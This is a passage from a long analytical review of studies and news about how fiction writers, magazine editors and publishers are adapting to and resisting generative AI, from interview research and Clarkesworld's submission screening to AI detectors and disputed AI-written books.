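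The surveys say more about writers' outlook than about their confidence. Of the fiction authors who used AI, 60% said it improved the quality of their writing, but no independent reader checked, and the answer doesn't show how they rated their ability to write without it. Among the American public, insecurity doesn't seem to be the main reason people use AI to write, since YouGov found that most of those who do are not among the least confident writers. None of these surveys tested writers' confidence in their aesthetic judgment. One fiction author who never uses AI told Bernoff that they could spot its writing "from a mile away". Several of the MFA-trained writers had been just as sure before they learned that they had preferred passages written by AI.

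## Interview studies: writers who resist AI and writers who use it

Long interviews show that some writers who oppose AI occasionally ask it for help, and that some who use it regularly won't let it write a sentence. Surveys sort writers into those who use AI and those who don't, but reveal little about how either group works.

### Job crafting

The management scholars Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton introduced the idea of job crafting to describe the changes that workers, rather than managers, make to their jobs, including how they see them. Later researchers divided it into approach crafting, in which people add to the parts of a job they value, and avoidance crafting, in which they cut back the parts they dislike. A novelist who takes on more public readings is doing the first, and one who gives up social media is doing the second. Both require some freedom to decide how to work, which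 freelance writers usually have.

Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2025) applied this idea in *AI Rivalry as a Craft*. They interviewed 25 writing professionals in the United States by video between March and June 2024. The participants averaged almost 18 years' experience and had known about AI writing tools for at least a year. Few were creative writers. The researchers list one poet, one fiction writer, one screenwriter and two authors, at least one of whom writes non-fiction. Most of the others worked in marketing, journalism, law or business writing.

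### Two ways to resist and two ways to adopt

Varanasi and colleagues grouped what participants did by their attitude to AI and by the type of crafting, which produced four strategies.

In "human-driven expansion", resisters did more of the work that shows a person is behind the text. A brand writer's agency had told its staff to generate copy with AI and then edit it. She found this demeaning, so she slipped in paragraphs of her own. This took longer, but she did it because "it keeps my writer spirit alive". A freelance web writer changed their profile picture to one of them teaching their daughter to write, so that clients wouldn't take them for "an AI bot". A non-fiction author went to readings to tell audiences how he worked.

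Other resisters narrowed their work, a strategy the researchers call "human-driven localization". The same brand writer checked clients' attitudes to AI before accepting work, and belonged to an online group that kept a list of "safe" clients. A poet hoped that poetry written entirely by people would become like printed books, which some publishers made into "a boutique object" after e-books arrived. A screenwriter who had once earned $10,000 for a script now did less research and wrote fewer drafts, because clients wanted scripts quickly and cheaply. Varanasi and colleagues warn that such shortcuts could backfire by making human work harder to tell from AI's. Grouping the poet with the screenwriter is odd, since the poet wanted to charge more for craft while the screenwriter was supplying less of it.

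Adopters who wanted to improve their work followed "GAI-driven expansion" (GAI is generative AI). A social media writer who also wrote scripts asked ChatGPT for a list of story beats, the main turning points of a plot, whenever he got stuck. He never used its beats unchanged, but found that having the list made it easier to invent his own. Using AI also required what the researchers call AI managerial labor, which includes writing prompts, checking the results and rearranging the day around both. A paralegal set aside two or three hours to finish a series of prompts in one sitting, because after a few days she could no longer follow her own reasoning. Varanasi and colleagues argue that such work may cancel out some of the time saved, though they didn't measure the time spent or the time saved.

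In "GAI-driven delegation", adopters handed over work they found slow, dull or hard. One spent a few minutes asking AI questions instead of hours searching databases. Four participants also delegated difficult skills that mattered to their profession. A woman who wrote scripts for short online videos had ChatGPT help with characters' voices for a young audience, which she would otherwise have learned by watching many shows and documentaries. Delegating a skill like this is more serious than delegating a database search, because she may never learn to write the dialogue her job requires.

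### AI rivalry

Psychologists define rivalry as a competitive relationship in which a person feels more involved and sees more at stake than the situation itself would explain. Varanasi and colleagues say that resisters had this relationship with AI. They formed a view of what AI did badly and tried to excel at those things. For example, a local journalist added interviews with residents and details of nearby businesses that a chatbot wouldn't have. The researchers found that this rivalry motivated people, which helps explain why someone would put more effort into a task after AI could do it cheaply.

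But sometimes the competitor was another writer who used AI, rather than AI itself. The screenwriter who cut back on research was afraid that clients would otherwise "go with the person who is using AI". That person would have lower costs, and a better script might not win back a client who cares mainly about price.

The researchers' boldest claim is that resisters changed both their identity and their practice, while adopters changed only their practice. They saw no identity work among adopters, meaning no effort to protect or revise their sense of who they are, and infer that these participants were comfortable with others seeing their work as a blend of their own and AI's.

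The claim is hard to separate from the two groups' jobs. Screenwriters and poets mostly resisted AI, while technical writers, grant writers and paralegals mostly adopted it. A paralegal who uses ChatGPT to draft the financial projections for a green card application isn't giving up a central part of her job. She might have reacted very differently if AI had taken over the part she was proudest of.

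Some participants also combined strategies for resisting AI with strategies for using it. The woman who delegated her characters' voices to AI also told the interviewers that a bond with the audience makes a writer hard to replace, which the researchers count as resistance. A ghostwriter of children's stories who avoided AI in his creative work spent hours trying to name a school for a shy duckling, then gave in and asked ChatGPT. He rejected all its suggestions, but they led him to a name of his own. The four strategies therefore describe people's choices on particular occasions better than they describe types of people.

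### Colleagues and junior writers

Resisters often sought out other people. One journalist pressed his newsroom for more stories with two bylines because colleagues made connections he would have missed. Adopters tended to need other people less. The owner of a company that published science-based content replaced its entire writing staff with ChatGPT and was relieved to stop "giving them therapy sessions" when they fell behind or had work rejected. Another participant used ChatGPT to help write the first draft of a report instead of waiting four or five days for an expert's answers, though she still sent the expert the draft.

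Varanasi and colleagues see two threats to jobs. Resisters were learning the skills of their peers, such as photography or graphic design, which could merge several jobs into one. Senior adopters were taking over the work of junior colleagues, which could eliminate those colleagues' jobs. The evidence for the second threat comes from only four senior participants, so it shows how junior writers can lose work but not how many have. Novelists also rarely employ junior writers. The nearest equivalent is the ghostwriter, whom some prolific self-published authors hire to keep up with demand.

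### Creative writers who use AI regularly

*From Pen to Prompt* (Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of how adoption affects creative writers. Between November 2023 and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 18 writers of fiction, poetry, song lyrics and personal essays who already used AI, most of them for a year or more. Each interview lasted 90 minutes, and the researchers spent about a third of that time watching the writer work on a current project, so they could check some of what writers said about their habits against what they did.

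Six of the writers used AI only for support, such as research and feedback, and wrote all the text themselves. Four wrote with it a few sentences at a time, and five had it draft whole scenes or chapters, which they then revised. The table gives some examples.

| Writer | What the writer kept | What the writer delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Short-story writer | Every full sentence | Ideas, research, finding words |
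| Personal essayist | All of the text | Warm-up exercises, research |
| Poet | Extensive redrafting | Unusual images, some first drafts |
| Fantasy novelist with carpal tunnel syndrome | The vision of the story, editing | First-draft prose |
| Romance novelist | The premise, editing | Plot points, prose |

Guo and colleagues describe the decision to use AI as depending on whether writers knew what they wanted to say and whether they knew how to say it. Those who knew both usually kept writing without help. Those who knew what they wanted to say but couldn't find the words might ask AI for a version, and those who had no clear idea might ask it for possibilities. One lyricist, who began with only a general topic, took a song's title from a phrase in the AI's suggestions.

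Guo and colleagues name four values that guided these choices: authenticity, ownership, creativity and craftsmanship. Authenticity meant that the writing still sounded like its author and said what the author meant. It mattered most in personal writing, and essayists were the most reluctant to accept AI text, even for tasks they found difficult. Craftsmanship meant intention, effort and quality. Many writers would ask for help only after trying themselves, or accept AI text only if they then rewrote it heavily. One novelist thought that because AI is "just going to extrapolate your foolishness", it would expose people who couldn't write without it.

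Several experienced writers gave AI tasks they could do well but found tedious, not just tasks they were bad at. One novelist, who had not mentioned the main character's hair colour in three books, used AI to write description. This let readers picture the setting and spared the novelist the work that led to burnout. Poets often wanted AI's writing to be strange rather than good. One said that its mistakes "suggest" more than familiar phrases do, because an odd line stays in the mind and prompts a response.

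Four of the writers relied on income from their books and needed to publish quickly. One said, "the more books I put out, the more money I make". Such writers may value craftsmanship as highly as the essayist does but have less freedom to act on it.

### Whether adopters do identity work

Guo and colleagues describe a good deal of identity work, though they don't use the term. Two writers in their study were protecting an existing idea of what makes someone the author. One, a romance novelist, tried to speed up a book in an unfamiliar genre by letting AI create the main plot. The book then felt less like the novelist's own, and the novelist decided to use less AI on the next one. The other, the essayist in the table, treated AI as a human companion and refused to use even one of its lines because there seemed to be no proper way to credit it.

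Others revised that idea, which Petriglieri calls meaning change. A science fiction writer first saw AI as a tool, then as a "ghostly co-writer", felt like "an imposter", and eventually came to think of ownership as shared. A fan fiction writer solved the same problem by thinking of themselves as the director and AI as the actor. For the fantasy novelist, the problem got worse as AI became good at matching their style. The novelist said the result "doesn't feel like 100% me" and credited about a third of it to AI.

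These cases contradict the claim that adopters change only their practice, at least for creative writers. The claim may still hold for people who write manuals or grant applications. The studies may also disagree partly because the interviewers asked different questions. Guo and colleagues asked directly about values, originality and ownership, while Varanasi and colleagues asked mainly about tasks, relationships and skills. But the resisters in Varanasi and colleagues' study answered the same questions as the adopters and brought up identity anyway, so the questions can't explain all of the difference.

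Guo and colleagues conclude that writers can build AI into their work without compromising their values, but at least two of their participants felt that they had lost something. The researchers also recruited partly through online groups devoted to AI and chose people with experience of writing with it, so anyone who had tried AI, felt like an impostor and stopped was unlikely to take part.

### Precarity and solidarity

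The strongest resistance appears in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2025), which reports a May 2024 survey of fiction writers. Participants answered in writing rather than in interviews. The researchers counted as professional anyone who had ever been paid for prose fiction, and recruited through writers' chat groups and the first author's Bluesky account. Of the 129 people who answered enough questions, 54 were both queer and disabled, and the researchers focused on this group. Its members earned a median of about $700 a year from writing, compared with $3,000 for the other 75.

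Both groups were pessimistic about AI, but the queer and disabled writers were more pessimistic. The evidence for that difference is fairly convincing. The other three differences the researchers report could easily be due to chance, because they compared the groups on about fifteen questions. Few of the writers blamed bias in AI against queer or disabled people. They mainly worried about an industry in which low advances, overworked publishers and dependence on Amazon had made careers insecure before AI arrived. One disabled writer, who struggled to find other work, said that AI had magnified an existing anxiety about ever making a living from fiction.

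The researchers closely analysed the answers of 16 members of this group, only three of whom had ever used AI. These writers objected that companies had trained models on copyrighted books without permission. They also said AI writing lacked "soul", which the researchers take to mean that nobody is consciously trying to tell the reader something. Faster or more ethical AI wouldn't resolve this objection. One novelist compared using AI to buying "a machine that would eat my ice cream for me".

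Many of the writers set boundaries, which the researchers arrange in four levels:

- Some try to keep AI away from their own books, for instance by asking for contract terms that rule it out in production and promotion.
- Some refuse to work with publishers that have used AI on anyone's books.
- Some avoid word processors, search engines and other software with AI features, even when this makes their work slower.
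- At least one had cut ties with people who weren't also boycotting AI.

The researchers interpret these boundaries as solidarity with cover artists, audiobook narrators and other people whose jobs AI threatens. They see online anger similarly, as a substitute for the collective bargaining that freelance novelists can't do. In 2024 the science fiction publisher Angry Robot proposed using AI to sort submissions, and dropped the plan within a week after writers protested. That protest worked, but an attack on a suspected AI user doesn't necessarily protect anyone, and the researchers offer no way to tell a useful protest from a harmful one.

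Writers can set boundaries out of fear for their careers as well as solidarity. The brand writer who vetted her clients told Varanasi and colleagues that being seen as "pro-[G]AI" was a sure way to end a career. People can join a boycott out of conviction, fear of their colleagues, or both, so researchers who hear only from those who are convinced will underestimate the role of fear.

Disability led other writers to use AI. The fantasy novelist with carpal tunnel syndrome had considered hiring a ghostwriter before AI made it possible to write again. A romance novelist in the same study, whose disabilities had prevented full-time work for most of adulthood, said that with AI "suddenly I am competitive". A full boycott would be much harder for the romance novelist than for someone who can type all day. *Precarity and Solidarity* drew on a network of writers who were strongly opposed to AI,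 and it can't show how common either reaction is among disabled writers.

### Disputes about authorship

Writers for stage and screen had similar arguments while trying out Fabula, an AI writing tool from Google DeepMind. Users can let Fabula generate a script or edit it at several levels, from the overall plan to single lines. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 experts, including playwrights, screenwriters, producers, performers and academics. Those who joined writing sessions used the tool for at most 90 minutes.

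The developers based the tool on the idea that a writer finds a story as much as creates one. They compared writing to searching Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. On this view, someone who keeps adjusting a plan and rejecting unsuitable versions is still an author, because the search reflects their taste.

Several participants rejected the comparison. An Indonesian-British writer and performer said it treated writing as riffing on knowledge "outside of you and not inside of you". A screenwriter and television producer didn't want to become "just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad". Another participant asked whether a story would still be theirs if a thousand people with similar prompts arrived at the same one. Others felt that they owned the result, and two of them attributed this to how much they had edited it. But three participants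 noted that AI had written most of their text.

The tool didn't always save effort either. A Polish playwright found that reading many amateurish versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch. Participants also worried about losing skills, since with some kinds of writing "you only get better by doing it". Many would have preferred help with planning or a critique of their own drafts, and the developers responded by adding a function that comments on existing scripts.

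Mirowski and colleagues built the tool they were testing and found participants through their own contacts, so their more favourable findings call for some caution. They had little reason to exaggerate the objections, though, which came from people willing to spend an afternoon with an AI company's software. Writers who would have refused would probably have objected more strongly. One playwright said "there is a difference between writing and creating text". The romance novelist Coral Hart is a strong test of that distinction.

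### Coral Hart

Hart, a South African who uses a pseudonym in public as well as on her books, reportedly produced more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year. A later AFP interview, published in The Straits Times as *370 books in 20 months* (2026), put her total at 371 titles since February 2025. Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, worked this out as one book every 1.75 days. By her own account, Hart has sold more than a million books and earned over $1 million so far in 2026.

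Before using AI, Hart had spent 14 years in publishing and written several dozen books. She then spent three months learning how the various models behave and building a system around them. She decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and the models write the draft. At first they wrote one paragraph at a time, and each paragraph took two or three prompts. By late 2026 they could draft a whole book in one sequence. Once a draft is finished, AI edits the story and looks for errors such as abandoned subplots and eyes that change colour. A human proofreader then removes remaining signs of AI and does some rewriting.

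Hart describes writing with AI as skilled work. She uses ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for structure and Grok for sex scenes, and says that simply asking for a book produces "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". She told The Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), that she is "not taking the human out of the equation", only the friction, the time and the business obstacles. She points out that some authors already hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up with Amazon's demand for new titles. Compared with those authors, she is using AI to replace the ghostwriters' work more than her own.

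Hart's account is plausible, since a beginner with a chatbot would be unlikely to match her sales. But she has trained several hundred people in her method and is about to sell software for AI authors, so she profits when people believe that the method takes expertise and that they can learn it. She also produces about four books a week, which would leave even a full-time author little more than a day to plan and check each one.

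Hart advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI unless the law requires it, citing safety. She has received tens of thousands of hateful messages and several death threats, and says authors who admit to using AI "get called names" and lose their place in the community. She mentions AI on her own books only when a sales platform insists. She also argues that readers never used to ask about her creative process, and that they return bad books whoever wrote them. In BFM.ru's *ИИ-писательница из ЮАР Корал Харт* (2026), an interview with the Russian radio station Business FM, she adds that slop existed before AI and will exist after it.

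The threats are a good reason for Hart to hide her legal name, but she already does, so she could put an AI label on her books without revealing who she is. Keeping the AI use secret mainly protects her pen name's reputation and sales. Her claim that "books are selling" is also weaker if the buyers don't know how she made them. They may have enjoyed the story and still have wanted to know, just as someone may like a sweater but feel cheated on learning that it wasn't handmade.

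### What counts as the writer's real work

Wilkins, a journalist at the website Futurism, calls Hart a "content creator" because "author" doesn't feel accurate. Hart would presumably answer that she invents the people and the plot and takes responsibility for the book. The romance novelist who felt less ownership of an AI-plotted book would partly agree, having said of one story that AI wrote the words but "I feel ownership of the idea". Many adopters see the real work as having the idea, directing the AI and judging the result. Another novelist read every word of an AI draft before giving it a "stamp of approval".

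Writers who resist AI think the real work is the writing itself. They believe that a writer discovers what to say by struggling to say it, and that readers respond to the person who went through this. Better output doesn't win them over because AI produces the page without that struggle, which they consider the only part worth doing. Several of the MFA-trained writers moved towards the same view after learning that they had preferred AI prose.

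The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Guo and colleagues quote, argues that a story of ten thousand words requires roughly ten thousand choices, while a prompt of a hundred words contains only about a hundred. His argument fits Hart's method fairly well, since the models choose nearly all the words. It applies less well to the writers Guo and colleagues watched, who made many choices outside their prompts as they rejected, combined and rewrote AI text sentence by sentence.

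Counting decisions doesn't fully settle the matter, because choosing a sentence from a list isn't the same as thinking of one. The television producer who disliked being an arbiter would have had plenty of decisions to make with Fabula, but he objected to the kind of decision. Film directors and editors make that kind of decision for a living, and few people would deny that a director is an artist. But a director's role is public, and the credits name the actors and the screenwriter, while most of Hart's readers have no way of knowing that Hart's role was like a director's.

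Some writers on both sides expect the market to divide. The poet who resisted AI hoped to sell human poetry as a boutique product. The romance novelist who drafts whole chapters with AI, and whose disabilities had prevented full-time work, predicted that writing without AI would become "like a craft art", comparable to weaving by hand when shirts are woven by machine. Neither could say how many writers such a market would support, though the precedent of hand weavers suggests few.

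## How the work of editors and publishers is changing

Somebody has to vouch for writing that is sold as made without AI, and much of that work has fallen to editors. They now have to judge whether a text was written with AI as well as how good it is, while some of their employers encourage them to use AI themselves.

### What editors do

Editors select, develop and correct writing. Magazines that accept unsolicited stories usually have assistants, called slush readers, who go through the submissions and pass a few on. Neil Clarke, editor of the American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, reports in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026) that the magazine received 14,805 submissions in 2025 and that 179 (1.21%) reached a second round. For large publishing houses, literary agents do most of this first sorting.

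Development means working with the author on a manuscript's larger problems. An editor might tell a novelist that the story really begins in the third chapter. Correction means fixing sentences, grammar and inconsistencies, such as a character's age changing between chapters. Self-published authors and those seeking an agent often pay freelancers for both.

Editors used to be able to assume that a person had meant every sentence. They had reason to encourage the writer when they rejected a clumsy but promising story, because the next one might be better, and to ask about an odd phrase, because the writer could explain it. Neither practice makes much sense if the person who sent the text didn't write it.

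### Clarkesworld's closure in 2023

Clarkesworld was an obvious target for people hoping to make money with ChatGPT. It paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words (Willison, 2023), so a 5,000-word story earned $600, and it accepted submissions all year. Clarke found that high-profile magazines that were always open suffered much more than those with lower pay or limited submission periods, because websites promoting "write for money" schemes tended to list them. He had already seen plagiarism rise in late 2022, and chatbots then led more people to try this "side hustle" (Fortune, 2023).

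Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) gives approximate monthly figures that a reader read off Clarke's graph: fewer than 20 up to October 2022, 50 in December, about 115 in January and nearly 350 in February when Clarke posted it. These are almost certainly counts of spam only, though the reader thought they covered all submissions. Clarke said that 38% of February's submissions had led to bans, and if 350 is 38% of that month's total, the magazine had received about 920 submissions.

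On 20 February, Clarke announced on Twitter that submissions were closed and added, "It shouldn't be hard to guess why." *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers, Writers* (Burke, 2024) compares the effect on science fiction writers and editors to an earthquake. The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction closed its online submissions for the same reason a few months later, and many other publishers followed, according to Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press.

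Much of the early AI fiction was easy to recognise. According to Post Alley (2024), many people had pasted Clarkesworld's guidelines into ChatGPT, including its warning that zombies and sexy vampires were hard to sell. But the magazine still had to deal with every story. The effort of writing had limited how many stories people could send, and ChatGPT removed most of that effort without reducing the time an editor needed to reject each story.

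### How Clarkesworld screens submissions

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with a new process, which Clarke explained in a blog post in May 2025. Software he wrote checks each submission and moves suspicious ones to a separate queue. He keeps the criteria secret and changes them regularly, as the developers of email spam filters do. Only Clarke reads this queue. He bans an author when he is certain that a story is generated or plagiarised. If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and flags the author for closer checks in future. If he thinks the software made a mistake, he returns the story to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these stories.

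Clarke says the system is meant to keep the slush readers' attention on stories worth reading, not to save time. It has handled surges much worse than the one that closed the magazine to submissions. Post Alley reported that AI was still generating about half of the magazine's 1,500 to 2,500 monthly submissions in mid-2024. Clarke has banned thousands of people.

The magazine refuses anything "translated, written, developed, or assisted" by AI tools. When they submit a story, authors must declare that they haven't used any, and they must confirm this in their contract if the magazine accepts it.

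The 2025 figures exclude stories that led to bans but include those Clarke suspected but wasn't sure about. Clarkesworld's monthly submissions rose by about 130 over the previous year, to 1,233, and suspicious stories rose by about the same number, so they apparently account for nearly all of the increase. Clarke adds that the first waves of AI submissions were entirely generated and came from outside the United States, whereas more of the AI submissions are now partly generated, and Americans send most of them. A partly generated story is harder to judge because its author may have written most of the sentences.

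The number of stories reaching the second round fell by 20, but Clarke doesn't blame AI. Editors did more of the first reading in 2025, and they are pickier than slush readers. The magazine accepted slightly more stories than in 2024.

Even a very accurate filter would inconvenience some honest writers. At Clarkesworld's volume, wrongly flagging 1% of human stories would put almost 150 submissions a year under suspicion. Clarke says a misclassified story is at worst delayed, by hours to a couple of weeks. This is true only if he notices the mistake, because he also rejects stories he is still unsure about. He says none of those rejected stories had a chance of reaching the second round, but he reads them knowing that the software has flagged them. A second editor who read the same stories without knowing about the flag could test whether suspicion affects Clarke's judgement of quality.

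### AI stories that editors accepted

When people ask why he doesn't judge AI stories on their merits, Clarke says that they are "nowhere near the standards we expect", and that his magazine doesn't want them anyway, just as it doesn't want romances. The first reason had weakened by autumn 2026. In *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, published in Apex Magazine that October, editor-in-chief Lesley Conner writes that several publishers and magazines had recently admitted publishing or nearly publishing an AI story. Apex, which prohibits AI stories, had printed one in its previous issue. So at least some AI stories were good enough to get past editors who were trying to keep them out. Clarke's second reason doesn't depend on quality, but acting on it requires editors to work out who or what wrote a story.

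Identifying AI writing is difficult even after publication. In *We Got Hosed* (2026), the editors of the literary magazine The Martello Journal apologize for publishing a piece that they believe AI wrote. On 30 November 2026 they received an anonymous email accusing one of their contributors of building much of a writing career on AI. The senders, who described themselves as academics experienced in identifying AI writing, had looked for common AI phrasings in the contributor's other work. They had also run that work through detectors, alone and mixed with human writing, to see whether the detectors could tell the two apart.

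The editors repeated these tests on the piece they had published. When they tested it alone, Pangram and a second detector, Winston, each gave it a 100% probability of being AI-generated. Both also flagged it in the mixed tests. The contributor denied using AI and suggested that a grammar checker might be responsible, but had no notes or drafts to show. The editors kept the piece online and withheld the contributor's name, partly because they couldn't be entirely certain and partly because their guidelines had never explicitly banned AI.

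The editors' evidence is fairly strong, but weaker than they suggest. They call it astronomically unlikely that two detectors with very low advertised error rates would both be wrong in so many tests. That would follow if the tests were independent, but something unusual in one writer's style or software could mislead both detectors repeatedly. The editors also recognised typical AI phrasings when they reread the piece, but such signs are much easier to find once someone has suggested that AI wrote the text.

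The editors say they didn't notice that the piece was AI-generated because it touched on AI in art, which they hate, and seemed to confirm their views. They enjoyed this so much that they overlooked flaws they might otherwise have caught. They also wonder whether the AI had been given their earlier issues to learn from. A skilled human writer could study a magazine and flatter its editors too, but AI makes this much easier to do for dozens of magazines at once.

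Editors were already unsure whether they could recognize AI writing before these cases. In The Cincinnati Review's *Sea Moss Spotlight*, written about two years after Clarkesworld's closure, a contributor to the magazine's blog would "like to think" they could detect AI fiction, but conceded that this might be a self-important human belief. Trained readers' preference for fine-tuned AI prose in the blind contest suggests that the doubt was reasonable.

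### What screening costs

Conner says Apex mainly lost time, energy and trust. Working out how the story got through, and how to prevent another, had been "all consuming". She resents feeling that she must treat every author as a suspect until their story is proven to be written by a human. For the first time in 15 years as an editor, she has seriously questioned whether the work is worth it. She expects the field to lose good editors and authors to the stress, and most people in it earn very little from the work, which makes it easier to leave. She makes clear that AI was not the only source of her exhaustion, since her grandmother was also seriously ill at the time.

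Writers bear some of the burden too. Strange Horizons, another speculative fiction magazine, says its contributors fear that they are competing with AI submissions and that somebody will falsely accuse them of using AI. "How do you prove you didn't?" it asks. This is hard for writers who, like the Martello contributor, have no notes or drafts. Some writers keep every draft, but others revise a single file and have no earlier versions to show.

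Strange Horizons says that it handles submissions "pretty much the same as always" and looks for good writing. This avoids questioning honest contributors, but it relies on editors to notice AI work as they read, which failed at Apex and the Martello Journal. The magazine also worries that editors who prefer a simulation to a human writer could stop new writers from developing, but its own approach does little to prevent this.

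A magazine can reduce its editors' workload by taking fewer submissions or by restricting who may submit. In 2025 Strange Horizons opened for general submissions once, with a limit of 1,000 stories, though it did not give AI as the reason. Such a limit caps the number of stories editors have to read, but it favours people who submit quickly, and AI users can produce stories fastest. Wildhouse Publishing describes editors turning to trusted sources of work, which probably keeps out AI fiction quite well but also excludes unknown writers.

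Clarke does the extra screening himself because he wants new and lesser-known writers to have a way into the magazine. But the time spent on AI has interrupted Clarkesworld's experiment with short submission periods for stories in languages other than English, which had produced very good results. Because the magazine also bans AI translation, writers who don't write in English must find a human translator or wait for these periods to return.

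A magazine's reputation is useful to writers because a publication credit shows that an editor chose their work. Clarkesworld has had to defend its reputation. In spring 2025 Google searches for the magazine returned AI summaries saying that it published AI-generated stories, and the claim stayed up for more than a month despite complaints. In autumn 2026 Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted an issue to how fiction imagines AI and deliberately included AI-generated fiction. Camestros Felapton (2026) recounts in *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making* that Clarkesworld complained the journal had also generated a biography of the supposed author that mentioned Clarkesworld, Strange Horizons and The Dark.

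### Clients who bring AI drafts

Some clients openly bring AI-generated text to freelance editors to fix. In *An Editor on Generative AI*, Daniels (2026) writes that over the previous eighteen months, a growing number of people using generative AI had asked for her editing services, not counting those who use only a spell-checker or similar help. She isn't trying to attract more of these clients, since her subtitle calls AI "The Tool That Blunts the User".

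This one editor's testimony can't show whether editors are gaining work overall. Some of her new clients might otherwise have written a draft themselves and hired her anyway. She also wouldn't hear from people who gave their manuscript to a chatbot instead of looking for an editor. Bernoff's survey doesn't settle the question either, because its figure for lost income combines many kinds of writing professionals.

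Editing an AI draft differs from editing a beginner's. An editor can often tell from a beginner's clumsy scene what the author was trying to do, and can help them do it. An AI draft may have smooth sentences but be repetitive or drift from its plot, as Lawrence found in the AI-written book he read. Such a draft may need a new structure when the client expects only a light polish. If the client can't say what a scene is for, the editor has to decide, and comes close to being a co-author.

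AI also introduces errors that ordinary editing isn't designed to catch. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that his non-fiction book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes before he discovered 26 faulty quotations. He attributes them to AI hallucination, in which models invent plausible details. An editor can revise the sentence around a quotation many times without checking whether anybody said it. Rosenbaum has an interest in stressing how many people missed the errors, since he was responsible for the book. His case is less relevant to novels, but memoirs and literary essays also quote real people.

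### AI inside publishing houses

Publishers have begun using AI themselves. On 28 October 2026, Wired published an investigation based on interviews with employees of the five largest American publishers (Hachette, HarperCollins, Macmillan, Penguin Random House, and Simon & Schuster) and with bestselling authors, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. One author found invented quotations from their novel in the publisher's marketing copy and said the publisher "gaslit" them when they complained, according to *Read This*, The A.V. Club's summary of the investigation.

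The invented quotations were in advertising for the book. Some authors also suspected publishers of using AI for revisions that didn't entirely make sense. An author can check a quotation against their own novel, but it is harder to establish that AI made a bad revision, because a person in a hurry could have made it too.

Macmillan employees described a 2024 party to welcome a chatbot called NOA. The company encouraged them to use it for performance review goals, emails, market research and brainstorming. One employee found it unhelpful and counterproductive, and Macmillan eventually phased it out. The company is now trying to bring in Google's Gemini. The A.V. Club says the purported reasons for such tools are productivity and efficiency, but it is plainly sceptical of them.

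Most of these are office tasks that any company might give a chatbot. Using one to evaluate the letters agents send to propose books would be more serious, because the chatbot would then be helping to choose which books to publish. Kelly Collins, a Macmillan vice president, told Wired that the company's leadership had issued no directives to use Gemini "for any part of the publishing process", including those letters. An editor with a full inbox could still decide to try it without being told to.

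Authors also resent publishers for using AI while suing the companies that make it. By September 2026, authors had at least 15 lawsuits under way against AI companies and publishers had filed about ten more, though some publishers were also "building bridges" with the industry, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). One author told Wired that publishers seemed to be "feeding at both sides of the trough". A publisher can object to unpaid copying of its books and still use the resulting software without strictly contradicting itself. But authors have reason to be annoyed if it collects a settlement over their books and then spends less on editing the next one.

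Publishers also have to decide how much AI use they will tolerate from authors. In Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026), the publishing journalist Jane Friedman says publishers and literary agents are struggling with what percentage of AI assistance means "we could lose more money than we stand to make". At least two major houses had withdrawn books over suspected AI use by August 2026. The limit Friedman describes is commercial, so it could loosen if readers came to mind AI less, but that wouldn't change Clarkesworld's ban on any AI assistance.

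### Whether editors' skill gains or loses value

The hopeful view is that good judgement becomes more valuable as text becomes more plentiful. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) reports that American publishers and self-publishing authors released over 4 million books in 2025, up 33% in a year, and that 3.5 million of them were self-published. Readers can sample only a tiny fraction of these books, so they need some way to choose.

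People don't necessarily need an editor to help them choose among self-published books, though. Amazon's search results and customer reviews already help, however imperfectly, and more books don't by themselves give anyone a reason to pay an editor. At magazines, the need for judgement has clearly risen, but pay hasn't obviously risen. Clarke has taken on more work to keep submissions open. When Conner wrote her essay, Apex was trying to raise $21,000 on Kickstarter for its 2027 issues and was less than halfway there. Daniels's new clients are better evidence for the hopeful view, because they are at least offering to pay.

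The pessimistic view is that publishers and authors will use software for tasks they used to pay editors to do. The Cincinnati Review's blogger feared that publishers would cut costs by replacing human copyeditors with "a souped-up Grammarly". Macmillan's failed chatbot is weak evidence against this, since models have improved a lot since 2024. Authors may switch before publishers do. Several of the writers whom Guo and colleagues interviewed asked AI for feedback on their drafts, which is part of what a developmental editor sells, though the study doesn't show that any of them would otherwise have hired one.

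Copyediting seems the most exposed to AI, because much of it follows rules and a publisher can save money on it without most readers noticing at once. Selection is probably safer at magazines and publishers that depend on authors' goodwill, as Angry Robot's quick retreat from sorting submissions with AI suggests. One author who spoke to Wired asked what authors were "even doing with traditional publishers anymore" if the publishers outsourced everything to a machine. A bestselling author could leave their publisher and keep their readers, but a first-time novelist has no readers yet and may have to accept whatever editing the publisher offers.

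## Prizewinners and published books accused of being written by AI

In 2026, suspicion of AI use spread from submissions to work that editors and juries had already chosen. Publishers withdrew novels, two prizes investigated their own winners, and authors who denied using AI had to show how they had written their work. Few of these disputes ended with an answer both sides accepted.

### *Shy Girl*

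In April 2026 Hachette pulled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* from bookshops after the detector Pangram attributed 78% of it to AI, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. The publisher also cancelled the American release.

For a book, a figure like 78% normally means the share of the text that the detector labels as AI, not the probability that the author cheated. It also can't show who added any AI text, since a co-writer or freelance editor may have worked on the manuscript too. Hachette's decision therefore doesn't prove that Ballard used AI. A publisher can stop selling a book it has lost confidence in without establishing who wrote each sentence.

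### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize and Granta

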